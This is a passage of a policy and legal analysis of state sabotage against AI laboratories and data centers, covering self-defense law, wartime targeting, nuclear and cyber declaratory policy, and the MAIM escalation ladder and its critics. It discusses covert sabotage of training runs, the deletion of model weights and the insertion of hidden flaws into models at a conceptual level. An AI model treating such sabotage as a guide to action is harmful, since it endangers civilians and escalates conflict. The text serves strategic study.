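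Even a clear armed attack does not permit an unlimited response. Australia states that force must be necessary to repel an actual or imminent attack and proportionate in scope, scale and duration. The state must also report its action to the Security Council. These conditions are hard to meet after sabotage, which may be over before anyone notices it. If no further attack is coming, a missile strike in response looks like punishment, which the right of self-defense does not cover.

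### Lawful targets in wartime

The targeting question arises only in an armed conflict, and the rules are the same for both sides, whoever started the war. The main text is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which dates from 1977. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it meets both of these conditions:

1. It makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use.
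2. Destroying, capturing or neutralizing it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

A tank meets the first condition by its nature, and a hill that overlooks a supply road meets it by its location. "Use" means present use, and "purpose" means intended future use. A data center is a plain building full of ordinary computers, so the argument for attacking it normally has to rest on its use or purpose. A contract to run a model for military intelligence is direct evidence of both. The building can become a civilian object again if the armed forces end the contract and move their work elsewhere.

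The protocol has no intermediate category for objects with both civilian and military uses. On the majority view, which the Tallinn experts shared, a data center that meets both conditions is a military objective even if 95 percent of its customers are civilians. But if the military work is in a clearly separate building, only that building is a lawful target.

Even when a target is lawful, the attacker must consider the incidental effects on civilians, according to the ICRC, the Red Cross organization that promotes the law of war. The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Most lawyers would count the deaths of the company's engineers, who are civilians. It is less clear how to count the services that civilian customers would lose. A patient's death would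 count if it happened because the hospital lost its records, but a week without online banking probably would not.

Several military powers have not joined the protocol. The international judge Fausto Pocar listed the United States, Israel and Iran among those that had not ratified it by 2001. The United States nevertheless accepts the protocol's definition of a military objective, but the Pentagon's law-of-war manual extends "military action" to activity that sustains a war, such as oil sales that pay for an army. Many other governments reject this interpretation.

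A rival could use the American interpretation against American laboratories by arguing that a large AI company sustains the war economy even if it has no military customers. A commercial target would then have little more legal protection than a military-linked one.

### An example: deleting a model's weights

Suppose a rival state gets into the network of an American company that supplies targeting software to the Army and deletes the weights of the model the software depends on. The computers still work and nobody is hurt.

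In peacetime, the deletion is probably not an armed attack. The company loses a few days' work if it has a backup, and may lose a training run that cost hundreds of millions of dollars if it doesn't. But the states that negotiated the Charter in 1945 rejected a proposal to treat economic pressure as force, and most lawyers still look for physical harm. Australia's broader definition of a use of force, reproduced in Cyber Law Toolkit's *Use of force*, includes damage to the victim state's "functioning". The deletion might meet that definition if the Army could not operate without the software. If the Army could replace the supplier, the company is too small a part of the state for the deletion to qualify.

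The answer could change if the Army was using the software in combat elsewhere, soldiers died because it failed, and the attacker could reasonably have expected those deaths. It could also change if the deletion was the first step of an invasion, since the government could then act against the invasion. The United States, on its own view of the law, would only have to show that the deletion was an illegal use of force.

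Suppose that the two countries are already at war. The first condition is easy to meet, because the Army's use of the model makes an effective contribution to military action. The second, a definite military advantage, depends on where the Army's copy is. If the Army has a separate copy that the company cannot reach, as Judge Lin found with Claude, the attack would only delay later versions, and that advantage may be too speculative to be "definite". If the Army reaches the model through the company's own servers, the attacker would gain an immediate advantage.

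The deletion may also fall outside the law of targeting. Most of the Tallinn experts thought that data were not an "object" because they are intangible. They also limited "attack" to operations likely to cause injury, death or physical damage, though a majority would include a loss of function if restoring it required replacing physical parts. On these views, deleting the weights is not an attack if the machines remain intact, and the rule against attacking civilian objects would not protect even a purely commercial model. The ICRC has objected that this approach gives essential civilian data too little protection. A missile strike on the company's building would be an attack on any definition, so the attacker would have to satisfy both conditions and the rule of proportionality.

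Without the military contract, the wartime missile strike would almost certainly be illegal, at least outside the broad American interpretation. The peacetime deletion would be treated much as before, because it was probably not an armed attack even with the contract. The litigation over the NotPetya cyberattack showed that insurers and their customers may need a different definition, because an insurance policy can have its own wording on war.

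### American declarations

A government planning sabotage will probably pay more attention to its rival's threats than to the Tallinn Manual. The United States has made such threats in two sets of documents, one on cyberspace and one on nuclear weapons.

In its *International Strategy for Cyberspace* (2011), the Obama administration said it would, where warranted, treat a hostile cyber operation like "any other threat to our country". It reserved the right to use diplomatic, informational, military and economic means, and promised to exhaust other options before using military force whenever it could. The first Trump administration's *National Cyber Strategy* (2018) was blunter but no more precise. It proposed to deter and, if necessary, punish those who used cyber tools maliciously.

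*President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America*, which the second Trump administration published in March 2026, comes closest to naming the facilities at issue here. In it, the administration promised to secure the data, infrastructure and models behind American leadership in AI. The passage on critical infrastructure lists data centers alongside "defense critical infrastructure and adjacent vendors". The administration also warned that it would not confine its responses to the "cyber" realm.

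These passages are in different parts of the strategy. The government intends to protect the data centers and vendors, but its warning about responses covers cyber threats in general. The strategy does not connect an attack on a laboratory to the use of force. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) notes that officials had promised an action plan but apparently did not release it with the strategy.

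The nuclear documents set a much higher threshold. The Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* limited the possible use of nuclear weapons to "extreme circumstances", which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Its examples were attacks on the civilian population or infrastructure of the United States, its allies or its partners, and on American or allied nuclear forces, their command and control, or their warning systems. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, called this addition unprecedented.

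According to Defense News' *Yes, a cyberattack could spur the president to launch a nuclear attack* (2018), a leaked draft referred explicitly to strategic attacks on nuclear command systems in space and cyberspace. The Pentagon replaced that line with a more general one before publication.

The Biden administration dropped the list of examples in 2022. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Strategy and Policy* (2022), a fact sheet on its review, refers to "high consequence attacks of a strategic nature using non-nuclear means" and describes the bar for nuclear use as very high. The review intentionally omitted any definition or examples of such attacks, and an official quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Officials Explain Biden’s Shift on Nuclear Policy* confirmed that it contained neither.

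It is not entirely clear which wording now applies. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March 2026 that there would be no formal posture review and that the declaratory policy of Trump's first term was "very good" (Liang, 2026, *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*). A narrower review of nuclear strategy went ahead instead. In August, Admiral Richard Correll of Strategic Command told reporters that declaratory policy had not changed (Breaking Defense, 2026). *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) reports the same positions for both officials.

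The most recent published policy dates from 2022, but Colby praised the 2018 version. Which version applies could matter to a data center operator, because only the 2018 wording includes infrastructure. On November 24, two senators were still asking for a classified briefing on the review, according to Defense Daily's *Markey, Merkley press Hegseth on administration’s tactical nuclear plans*.

Deleting one company's weights would fall far below either nuclear threshold. Sabotaging an AI system that helped detect incoming missiles might well meet the 2018 description, even if a private company ran the system.

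### NATO, Russia and China

NATO's members agreed in 2014 that a cyberattack could lead them to invoke Article 5, the alliance's promise of collective defense, and that they would decide case by case. In 2021 they added that several significant cyberattacks might together amount to an armed attack, and they repeated this in their 2022 Strategic Concept. A slow campaign against many laboratories could therefore qualify even if no single intrusion did.

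NATO's Article 5 lets each ally choose the action it considers necessary, which need not be military. After a 2022 cyberattack on its government services, which it blamed on Iran, Albania considered invoking Article 5 but instead cut diplomatic relations with Iran. The treaty also applies only within a defined area, which does not include an American company's data center in the Gulf.

Russia issued a new nuclear doctrine in November 2024 under which it may consider nuclear use if conventional aggression creates a critical threat to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. The 2020 version required a threat to the existence of the Russian state.

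Another condition, already in the 2020 version, is more relevant to sabotage. It covers hostile action against critically important state or military facilities if disabling them would disrupt Russia's nuclear response. A cyberattack could qualify, because the wording is not limited to missiles and bombs. A commercial data center would presumably fall under this condition only if the nuclear forces depended on it, and an outsider might not know whether they did. A further condition covers a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones that cross the Russian border, so a large drone raid could meet it whatever the target.

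China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and it repeated the promise in a white paper in November 2025. It has said much less about when it would use conventional force. In its 2019 defense white paper, it promised to counterattack if attacked but did not define an attack. In a 2021 paper on cyberspace, the government urged caution in applying the law on the use of force there, because it did not want cyberspace to become a battlefield. Chinese law gives officials more room than these statements suggest, because since 2021 the National Defense Law has included threats to China's "development interests" among the grounds for mobilization. An official could easily call a leading AI laboratory a development interest.

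| Declaration | Defense contractors | Cloud providers and data centers | AI laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cyberspace strategy, 2011 | Absent | Implied, as networks | Absent |
| US nuclear policy, 2018 | Implied, as infrastructure | Implied, as infrastructure | Implied at most |
| US nuclear policy, 2022 | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| US cyber strategy, 2026 | Implied, as vendors to be protected | Data centers named, for protection | Models and AI infrastructure named, for protection |
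| NATO Strategic Concept, 2022 | Absent | Implied, as critical infrastructure | Absent |
| Russian nuclear doctrine, 2024 | Implied if nuclear forces depend on them | Implied if nuclear forces depend on them | Implied if nuclear forces depend on them |
| Chinese statements and law | Absent | Absent | Implied at most, as a development interest |

None of these governments has publicly promised to use force if someone sabotages an AI laboratory. For now, such sabotage is therefore fairly unlikely to trigger an existing commitment, at least if it causes no deaths and does not affect nuclear forces.

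### The argument over vague thresholds

Governments are often vague on purpose. In the 2018 review, the Pentagon said it wanted to keep "some ambiguity" about what might lead to a nuclear response. The 2022 fact sheet gives the usual justification, that the approach "complicates adversary decision making". A rival that knows exactly where the threshold is can attack just below it. A vague threshold also spares the government from choosing between a war it does not want and a broken promise.

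Suppose, for illustration, that deleting a model's weights would bring an attacker 10 units of benefit and that retaliation would do it 100 units of harm. The attacker goes ahead if the probability of retaliation is below 10%, because the expected harm is then smaller than the benefit.

If the victim has clearly said that it will use force only when people die, the attacker expects no retaliation for a deletion and carries it out. If the victim has been vague and the attacker sees a 20 percent chance of retaliation, its expected loss is 20 and it holds back. In that case, the victim has deterred the deletion without promising to retaliate.

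But an attacker that values the deletion at 30 would go ahead, and the victim would retaliate one time in five. If the attacker that values the deletion at 10 wrongly puts the chance of retaliation at 5 percent, it expects to lose only 5 and also goes ahead. Vagueness makes such mistakes more likely. A clear and believable promise to retaliate for any deletion would have deterred all of these attackers. Vagueness is therefore most useful to a government that would rather not retaliate, and its rivals may realize this.

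A government that never says which functions it considers vital also gives a cautious attacker no reason to choose a less dangerous target. A rival that wants only to slow a training run may not realize that one laboratory is much riskier to attack than another. Supporters of MAIM have a similar reason to want clear red lines, because deterrence by sabotage requires each side to know which AI projects the other will not tolerate.

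A government can state what it is protecting without saying how it would respond to an attack. The 2018 nuclear policy partly did this by singling out command and warning systems without specifying a response. A similar statement about AI could cover any system that supports nuclear warning, including one run by a private company. This seems better than being vague about both the targets and the response, because it warns rivals away from the most dangerous targets without committing the government to war over every intrusion. But attackers would still not know which buildings to avoid, and few governments would want to publish that list.

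## The escalation ladder proposed in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) want rivals to agree in advance on what an act of sabotage means and what may follow it. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published the proposal in March 2025. It includes an escalation ladder on which a state would start with quiet measures and move to more damaging ones only if its rival carried on. For this form of calibrated signaling to work, the victim must know who is responsible, recognize the limit on the sabotage, and interpret that limit correctly. Both sides also need a point at which they can stop.

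Mutual Assured AI Malfunction concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. It argues that a state would feel threatened if a rival were about to build such a system. If the rival kept control of the system, it could dominate everyone else, and if it lost control, everyone would be in danger. The state would therefore rather disable the project than wait. According to the proposal, each side knows this about the other, which should discourage both from trying to build superintelligence.

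MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. Under MAIM, however, a state would attack before its rival finished its project, rather than threaten to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare such an attack to American action against Iran's nuclear program. They also describe sabotage as a way of communicating, in which a state takes steadily stronger measures to show that it is increasingly alarmed and willing to go further.

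### The five rungs

The ladder runs from spying to something close to war:

1. Espionage, in which spies find out what a rival's AI project is doing.
2. Covert sabotage, which makes a training run go wrong without revealing that anyone interfered. The authors' precedent is Stuxnet, the software that secretly damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.
3. Overt cyberattack, which visibly stops work at a data center, for example by disabling its cooling or power.
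4. Kinetic attack on data centers or power plants.
5. Broader hostilities, in which a state threatens or attacks things that have nothing to do with AI.

Sabotage becomes overt at the third rung and involves physical force from the fourth. Both changes would probably be thresholds in Kahn's sense, because the victim's public would notice overt sabotage and its generals could not ignore a physical attack.

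The top rung also moves from deterrence by denial to deterrence by punishment. *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by MIRI, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, distinguishes the two. Denial makes an unwanted action likely to fail, as sabotage of the AI project would, while punishment imposes harm even if the action succeeds, as an attack on an unrelated port or pipeline would. According to MIRI, strategists often consider punishment less stable and more escalatory than denial.

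Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* arranges the rungs differently. It lists six kinds of attack that China might make on American AI, with frequent assassinations of leading researchers between unattributed sabotage and missile strikes, and two uses of nuclear weapons at the top. Delaney was deliberately adding his own ideas to the original ladder. But if friendly analysts working from the same paper produce different ladders, two hostile governments could easily do so too, and a state can't show restraint by stopping at a rung that its rival doesn't recognize.

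### The safeguards

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the ladder needs other measures to support it. They want AI powers to clarify it with one another beforehand, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for something worse. They want companies to build large data centers in remote places, where a strike would kill fewer people. They also want governments to allow inspections and other forms of transparency, and to use what they learn to spare data centers that pose no threat. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should avoid hardening their AI projects against sabotage in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation.

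These precautions are sensible for a laboratory with no military customers, but most of them work less well for a military-linked one. Remote siting, for example, protects civilians but does not make a site politically unimportant. A missile strike on a data center at Edwards Air Force Base, in the Mojave Desert, might kill very few people, but the victim would still see it as an attack on a military base. Delaney suggests improving the rule by building data centers away from critical military infrastructure as well as cities, but the Air Force plans to build them on its bases.

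Inspections would expose military secrets, and the advice to limit cybersecurity may be even harder to follow. Delaney lists not pursuing the highest level of cybersecurity among the measures that would support MAIM, so that rivals can see into each other's projects and use cyberattacks instead of missiles. A defense ministry could hardly accept that from the company that supplies its targeting software. If the company tightened its security, the rival would not know whether the company was protecting the ministry's data or an attempt to build superintelligence.

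### Where ordinary military use belongs

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction proposes that states distinguish "destabilizing AI projects" from acceptable use, but its deterrence chapter gives only consumer services as an example of what to spare. Its clearest example of a destabilizing project is an "intelligence recursion," in which a large fleet of AI systems does AI research without human help. A model that searches drone footage for a defense ministry is neither a consumer service nor an intelligence recursion.

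The proposal also recommends that states use AI to strengthen their armed forces as well as their economies, so it can't treat all military AI as grounds for sabotage, and ordinary military use would seem to be acceptable. But the deterrence chapter doesn't say so, and a rival could reach the opposite conclusion from MAIM's own reasoning, which justifies sabotage by the danger of military domination. Hendrycks and Khoja mention missile defenses, drones and destructive cyberweapons among the weapons that a superintelligent system might produce. Such weapons seem most likely to come from a laboratory that trains the best models and already works for the armed forces.

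A military contract could give a rival more reason to attack an AI laboratory while making the attack more dangerous. States could reduce the problem by declaring that they object only to automated AI research, not to running an existing model for the armed forces. They would still need a way to check which of the two a laboratory is doing, because the same computers can do both.

### One attack on three workloads

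Suppose a company uses one remote data center to serve a public chatbot, train a frontier model, and run an older model that helps its country's defense ministry search drone footage. A rival government has publicly said it will not tolerate AI that can automate AI research, and it believes the new model will be able to do this. It disables the data center's cooling with a cyberattack, and the operators switch everything off. An hour later, the rival government claims responsibility, says the training run was its only target, and promises to do nothing more if the company abandons the run.

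| Workload | What the attacker intends | What the victim may conclude | What the victim loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | Nothing; the outage is a side effect | The rival is willing to hurt civilians and companies | Some hours of service, if other sites can take over |
| Frontier training | To stop this project | The rival wants to hold the country back | Work since the last saved copy, and the time needed for repairs |
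| Military model | Nothing; the outage is a side effect | The rival may be preparing for war | Very little with a backup; perhaps vital surveillance without one |

The ministry loses its service before the attacking state explains why. Officials then have to decide whether to believe the explanation, and a government planning a war would have good reason to give the same one.

In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, 10 of the 59 attacks on a military-linked laboratory came before a war. Suppose that 90 percent of the attackers that only wanted to slow AI would make the announcement, and that 60 percent of those planning a war would make it as a deception. About 44 announcements would then be honest and 6 false, so hearing one would lower the chance that an attack precedes a war only from about 17 percent to about 12 percent.

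Military calm would be more convincing than a public statement because it is harder to fake. Suppose that 95 percent of peaceful attackers would show no military preparations over the next few days, while only 20 percent of those planning a war could hide theirs. A victim that saw no preparations would then put the chance of war at about 4 percent. These figures are illustrative, like the earlier ones, but an attacker trying to reassure the victim would do better to focus on keeping its forces visibly inactive than on wording its statement.

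However, the victim may not wait a few days. If it puts its forces on alert on the first night as a precaution, the attacker may do the same to protect itself, and the victim then loses the best evidence that the attack was limited.

The demand to abandon the run creates a further difficulty. It gives the attacker the stopping point that every limited attack needs, but to comply, the victim must give up a commercial project while under attack and, if the ministry was waiting for the new model, a military improvement as well. Suppose the company repairs the cooling in ten days and resumes training from a saved copy. The attacker must then either accept failure or move up to the next rung, a kinetic attack. The victim would see a missile strike less than two weeks after a cyberattack on the same military service, and would probably doubt that the training run was the target.

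The attacker could avoid most of this by choosing a site that only trained models, if it could find an important one. It could also warn the victim, but that would give the company time to save its work and strengthen its defenses.

### Covert attacks and the cost of silence

*Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* argues that some cyberattacks would leave few visible signs and could severely disrupt a project with "minimal diplomatic fallout". This is plausible while the attack stays hidden, and perhaps also if the victim discovers it and prefers not to say so, though the attacker cannot control either condition for long.

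Covert attacks also make poor signals. If a laboratory mistakes sabotage of its training run for a software bug, it fixes the problem and starts again. The attack delays the project, but the laboratory's government learns nothing about the attacker's resolve, limits or demands.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not depend on attribution, since the risk of sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody can prove who is responsible. They are right that a company has less reason to spend billions of dollars on a training run if it expects somebody to ruin it. But their argument covers only deterrence by denial. If a state uses early attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line, the rival has to know that an attack took place and whose line it crossed. The ladder can therefore offer secrecy on its lower rungs and clear signals on its higher ones, but it can't easily offer both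 at once.

An attacker could privately tell the victim's government that it was responsible and what it wanted. The victim's leaders would then have this information without facing public pressure to respond. But they would have to trust the word of a state that had just sabotaged them, and an official on either side could leak the conversation.

Covert sabotage, the ladder's second rung, is especially risky at a military-linked laboratory and may cause more alarm there than an overt attack, the third rung. If the army discovers months later that a model was tampered with, it has reason to doubt every copy it already has. It may also wonder whether the attacker meant to weaken its forces before a war. An overt attack on the laboratory's cooling would be easier to understand and quicker to repair.

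Delaney points out that China might insert hidden flaws into American models, or merely claim to have, and that the United States might then be unable to trust its models for sensitive work. He counts this in MAIM's favor because it would make military domination through AI harder. It could also push leaders to act early, as CSET warned.

### Self-defense or coercion

RAND, an American research organization, published one of the earliest criticisms in the same month as the proposal. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) objected that threatening to sabotage another country's AI development is unilateral and coercive. They also warned that states would attack too early on poor intelligence, and they doubted that the threat would work. A state that gives up its project loses much the same thing as a state whose project someone else destroys,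 so it might as well keep going and hope to avoid sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state trying to dominate everyone is the coercive one and that sabotage is a proportionate way to defend the balance of power. Current law does not support them, because training a model is not an armed attack, even if a military contractor does it. They concede that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect norms to change as governments understand the danger. Until norms change, a state whose data center was hit by a missile would have a stronger claim to self-defense than the state that launched it.

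*Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* is more convincing on whether sabotage would be effective. It argues that even a state determined to continue would have to spend money and time on protection, which would slow it down. It adds that a state that continues despite several rounds of sabotage and refuses to negotiate will have confirmed its belligerent intentions. That inference is weak for a military-linked laboratory. A government might protect the laboratory and refuse inspections simply because its army depends on it, and the rival would then mistake ordinary defense for proof of aggression.

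### Red lines and what a rival can see

MIRI sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence. The deterrer is the state making the threat, and the red line is the point at which it will act.

1. The rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The deterrer can monitor the red line.
3. The deterrer can communicate it clearly.
4. The rival believes that the deterrer can carry out the threat.
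5. The rival believes that the deterrer is willing to.
6. The threatened cost is greater than what the rival would gain.
7. The rival responds to costs and benefits.

MIRI considers the red lines the proposal's most serious weakness. AI systems take over research gradually, so a rival can advance in steps too small to justify an attack. Automated research is also a very late red line, since it might lead to a decisive advantage before anyone could respond. MIRI also considers the proposal circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to win inspections, but a state would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

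Jason Ross Arnold covers the monitoring problem in more detail in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Chips and data centers are the easiest to count, but a better algorithm can matter as much, as the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek showed when it surprised American officials in January 2025. Progress may come faster than spies can report it, and they have to watch many laboratories at once, some with several sites. Spying can itself raise tensions, partly because a spy who learns how far a rival has got may also learn how to catch up.

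Arnold imagines the United States seeing China stockpile advanced chips and concluding that China is close to superintelligence, when it is only preparing a national cloud service. That service could belong to the army, in which case an American attack based on this mistake would also be an attack on China's armed forces. Arnold doubts that either country could tell acceptable use from a destabilizing project accurately and in time.

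Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of this but deny that MAIM is to blame. They argue that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make a race to superintelligence dangerous under any doctrine, and that states would be tempted to attack each other's projects even if nobody had proposed an escalation ladder. They also think there would be more time than the critics fear, because in most projections the step from automated research to superintelligence takes months or years.

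This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks MAIM created the danger, but it is less convincing as a defense of the doctrine, because a government that has publicly accepted sabotage as normal may resort to it sooner. The doctrine reduces escalation only if clearer expectations prevent more attacks than official approval encourages.

MIRI proposes drawing the red line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centers. A rival could see either far more easily than a change in how a laboratory does research. But a line at large data centers would also cover military ones. States would have to either exempt military data centers, which would leave an obvious hiding place for a superintelligence project, or treat their own armed forces' computers as legitimate targets for sabotage.

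### Whether the saboteur would be deterred

Sabotage might also fail, or frighten the state that carries it out more than the target. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence on seven points and find it weaker on all of them. Unlike a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable and almost certain to do terrible damage, an attack on an AI project might be hard to recognize and do limited damage, since the owner can rebuild a data center or move the training elsewhere. MIRI likewise expects sabotage to cause delay, which may not be enough to stop a state that believes its survival is at stake. A state that wanted to make a stronger threat would have to move from denial to punishment.

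Hendrycks and Khoja call such comparisons unhelpful, because MAIM rests on preemption and does not need a guaranteed second strike. That removes some of the seven points, including the one about retaliation, but not Wildeford and Delaney's most important objection, which is that the victim can deter the sabotage by threatening to retaliate. They cite the 2018 American nuclear policy as a threat to answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, though its published text was less specific. China would have to consider that possibility before attacking an American data center, especially if the attack also affected nuclear warning systems.

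Hendrycks and Khoja use the same American threats to show that a deterrent can work without precise red lines. They observe that American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to the worst cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and that nobody has taken down the American power grid. Ambiguity may well have helped, although rivals could have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. But if an ambiguous threat protects the grid, it should also protect a data center, particularly one that the Pentagon uses, so the example supports the victim's deterrent at least as much as the saboteur's.

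A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, accepted part of this argument. The commenter called a threat of all-out retaliation "effective hardening" and considered it plausible but destabilizing. A military contract makes this kind of hardening easier, because the government has already promised to defend its armed forces.

Delaney has put rough numbers on the whole argument. He sees a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he sees a 60 percent chance that China would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months. If both of those things happened, he sees a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give MAIM about a 25 percent chance of restraining the United States:

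0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

The same figures also give the chance of a more dangerous outcome, in which China attacks and the United States does not back down:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 ≈ 0.17

If military ties made Washington more determined and reduced its chance of backing down from 60 to 40 percent, the chance of restraint would fall from 25 to 17 percent and the chance of continued confrontation would rise from 17 to 25 percent. Delaney's discussion implies that China might anticipate this and attack less often. His figures are one researcher's judgments, but they show how much depends on the victim's response, the factor a military role is most likely to change.

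The published criticisms are also not fully independent. Wildeford and Delaney build on the RAND commentary, and MIRI takes its conditions partly from earlier work by Michael Mazarr, who co-wrote the commentary. Their agreement that red lines are a problem is therefore weaker evidence than four separate findings would be, but Hendrycks and Khoja's replies leave much of that problem unsolved.

### Alternatives to threatening sabotage

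Some of the same critics have proposed other ways to prevent attacks on AI projects. Karl Mueller, who co-wrote the RAND commentary, sorts them into three approaches in his essay for the collection by Kreps and colleagues. A state can hide, harden or duplicate its facilities so that an attack seems likely to fail (denial), threaten to retaliate (punishment), or use transparency or shared technology to give its rival less reason to attack (reassurance).

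Punishment works best against a missile strike, which everyone can see, and much less well against covert sabotage, which the victim may be unable to attribute. Mueller also stresses that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, whether or not they are right. Reassurance addresses those beliefs directly, but a military-linked laboratory would find it harder to reassure rivals because it has more to hide.

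*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) relies mainly on denial. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across a very wide range of tasks. The paper proposes making the American AI ecosystem resilient enough that conflict would be less tempting and would interrupt progress less. The idea draws on the Cold War, when a state whose nuclear force could ride out a first strike had less reason to fire early.

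That logic applies well to military-linked sites. If the defense ministry in the three-workload example had a working backup, its officials could spend several days investigating before they moved any forces, which is long enough to see whether the attacker was preparing for war. The drawback, as MAIM's supporters would point out, is that rivals can't stop a project that can survive sabotage. A frightened rival might skip the lower rungs of the ladder, or attack before the protection was complete.

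Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. Each would also watch the other closely, keep up in AI, and prepare its society for accidents and misuse. Mazarr calls this "Resilient Equilibrium". It also includes the ability to retaliate, so it uses all three of Mueller's approaches.

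Mazarr thinks states can safely give up the threat of sabotage because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields, with no single moment at which one country could take control. If automated research instead produces a sudden lead, states that had promised restraint would be under pressure to break that promise just when it mattered. Mazarr acknowledges that leaders who expected a sudden change might behave as MAIM predicts.

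A pledge of restraint would also need to address data centers that do military work. A pledge not to attack a rival's AI progress doesn't settle whether a state may attack a data center that is helping to choose targets in a war over Taiwan, and the law of war might well allow such an attack. The two governments could agree that the pledge covers training sites even in wartime, as long as no military work takes place there. Each would then have a reason to keep military work out of its most valuable laboratories.

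## The Sony Pictures and NotPetya attacks on commercial companies

Keeping military work out of a laboratory reduces the risk of escalation only if governments respond more mildly to attacks on companies that do no military work. Two cyberattacks on such companies provide a baseline for how governments respond. One hit the film studio Sony Pictures in 2014. The other, in 2017, used the NotPetya malware, which disabled companies in dozens of countries. In both cases the United States blamed a foreign government and imposed sanctions but never openly used force.

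### Sony Pictures

In late 2014 Sony Pictures was preparing to release *The Interview*, a comedy depicting the assassination of North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un. That November, the studio confirmed that a cyberattack had destroyed some of its systems and that the attackers had stolen large amounts of business and personal information. Hackers calling themselves the Guardians of Peace claimed responsibility and threatened the studio, its employees and cinemas, according to an FBI statement reproduced in *FBI Update on Sony Investigation* (Dissent, 2014). Sony cancelled the Christmas Day release, but independent cinemas later showed the film and Sony sold it online (The Washington Times, 2015).

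The FBI blamed the North Korean government on December 19, less than a month after Sony confirmed the attack. It relied partly on a technical analysis of the malware that deleted the data, but said it couldn't disclose all its sources and methods, according to Krebs on Security (2014). Good Morning America reported that some outside experts doubted the finding, while an official told reporters the administration remained "very confident". North Korea denied involvement but applauded the hackers.

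In a CNN interview broadcast two days after the FBI's statement, President Obama said he did not think the attack was an act of war. He called it "an act of cyber vandalism that was very costly, very expensive" and promised a proportionate response. Senator John McCain was among those who called it an act of war, according to The Fiscal Times' *Obama Downplays Sony Hacking* (2014).

On January 2, 12 days after calling the cyberattack "vandalism," Obama signed *Executive Order 13687* (Obama, 2015), which named it as part of a continuing threat to American national security, along with North Korea's human rights abuses and its violations of UN resolutions. That wording is partly a formality, because the law he used allows a president to impose sanctions only after declaring an emergency. Even so, his first description did not commit him for long, since he changed it without any change in the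 facts.

The order led to sanctions on ten people and three organizations. These were the first American sanctions to punish North Korea for cyberattacks, according to an Associated Press report carried by MPR News, *Obama authorizes new sanctions on North Korea over Sony hack* (2015). The sanctions probably did little material harm. A sanctions lawyer's commentary at SanctionLaw notes that all three organizations were already under sanctions and that the government linked only one of them to cyber operations.

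The sanctions may not have been the whole response. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on the Executive Order* (2015) called them "the first aspect of our response". North Korea's internet connection had failed repeatedly over the previous week, and officials would not say whether the United States was involved. If it was, the response was more forceful than it looked, though still far short of an air strike.

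### NotPetya

The NotPetya attackers began by compromising updates to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program that businesses use to send tax and invoice data to the government. On June 27, 2017, the malware started making M.E.Doc customers' computers unusable. It displayed a ransom demand, but the British government later concluded that its main purpose was disruption. According to the Australian Government, it interrupted banks, power companies, airports and metro services in Ukraine.

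Foreign companies with offices in Ukraine also used M.E.Doc, and the malware spread from those offices through the companies' worldwide networks. At the American drug maker Merck, it infected about 10,000 machines within 90 seconds and more than 40,000 in the end. It reached at least 64 countries, including Russia, where the country's largest oil producer, Rosneft, was among the victims.

The Danish shipping company Maersk lost about $300 million to NotPetya, FedEx $400 million and Merck $870 million, according to a WIRED list on Zinio. Merck also had to borrow vaccines from an American emergency stockpile, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. A White House assessment put the total damage at more than $10 billion. Tom Bossert, President Trump's most senior cybersecurity official at the time of the attack, confirmed that figure for WIRED's *The Untold Story of NotPetya, the Most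 Devastating Cyberattack in History* (2018).

The security firm ESET estimated that 80 percent of the damage was in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). This does not fit well with the $10 billion total, because the six companies on WIRED's list reported losses of about $2.3 billion, mostly outside Ukraine, which is more than a fifth of that total. ESET's figure may be a better estimate of the share of infected machines than of financial losses.

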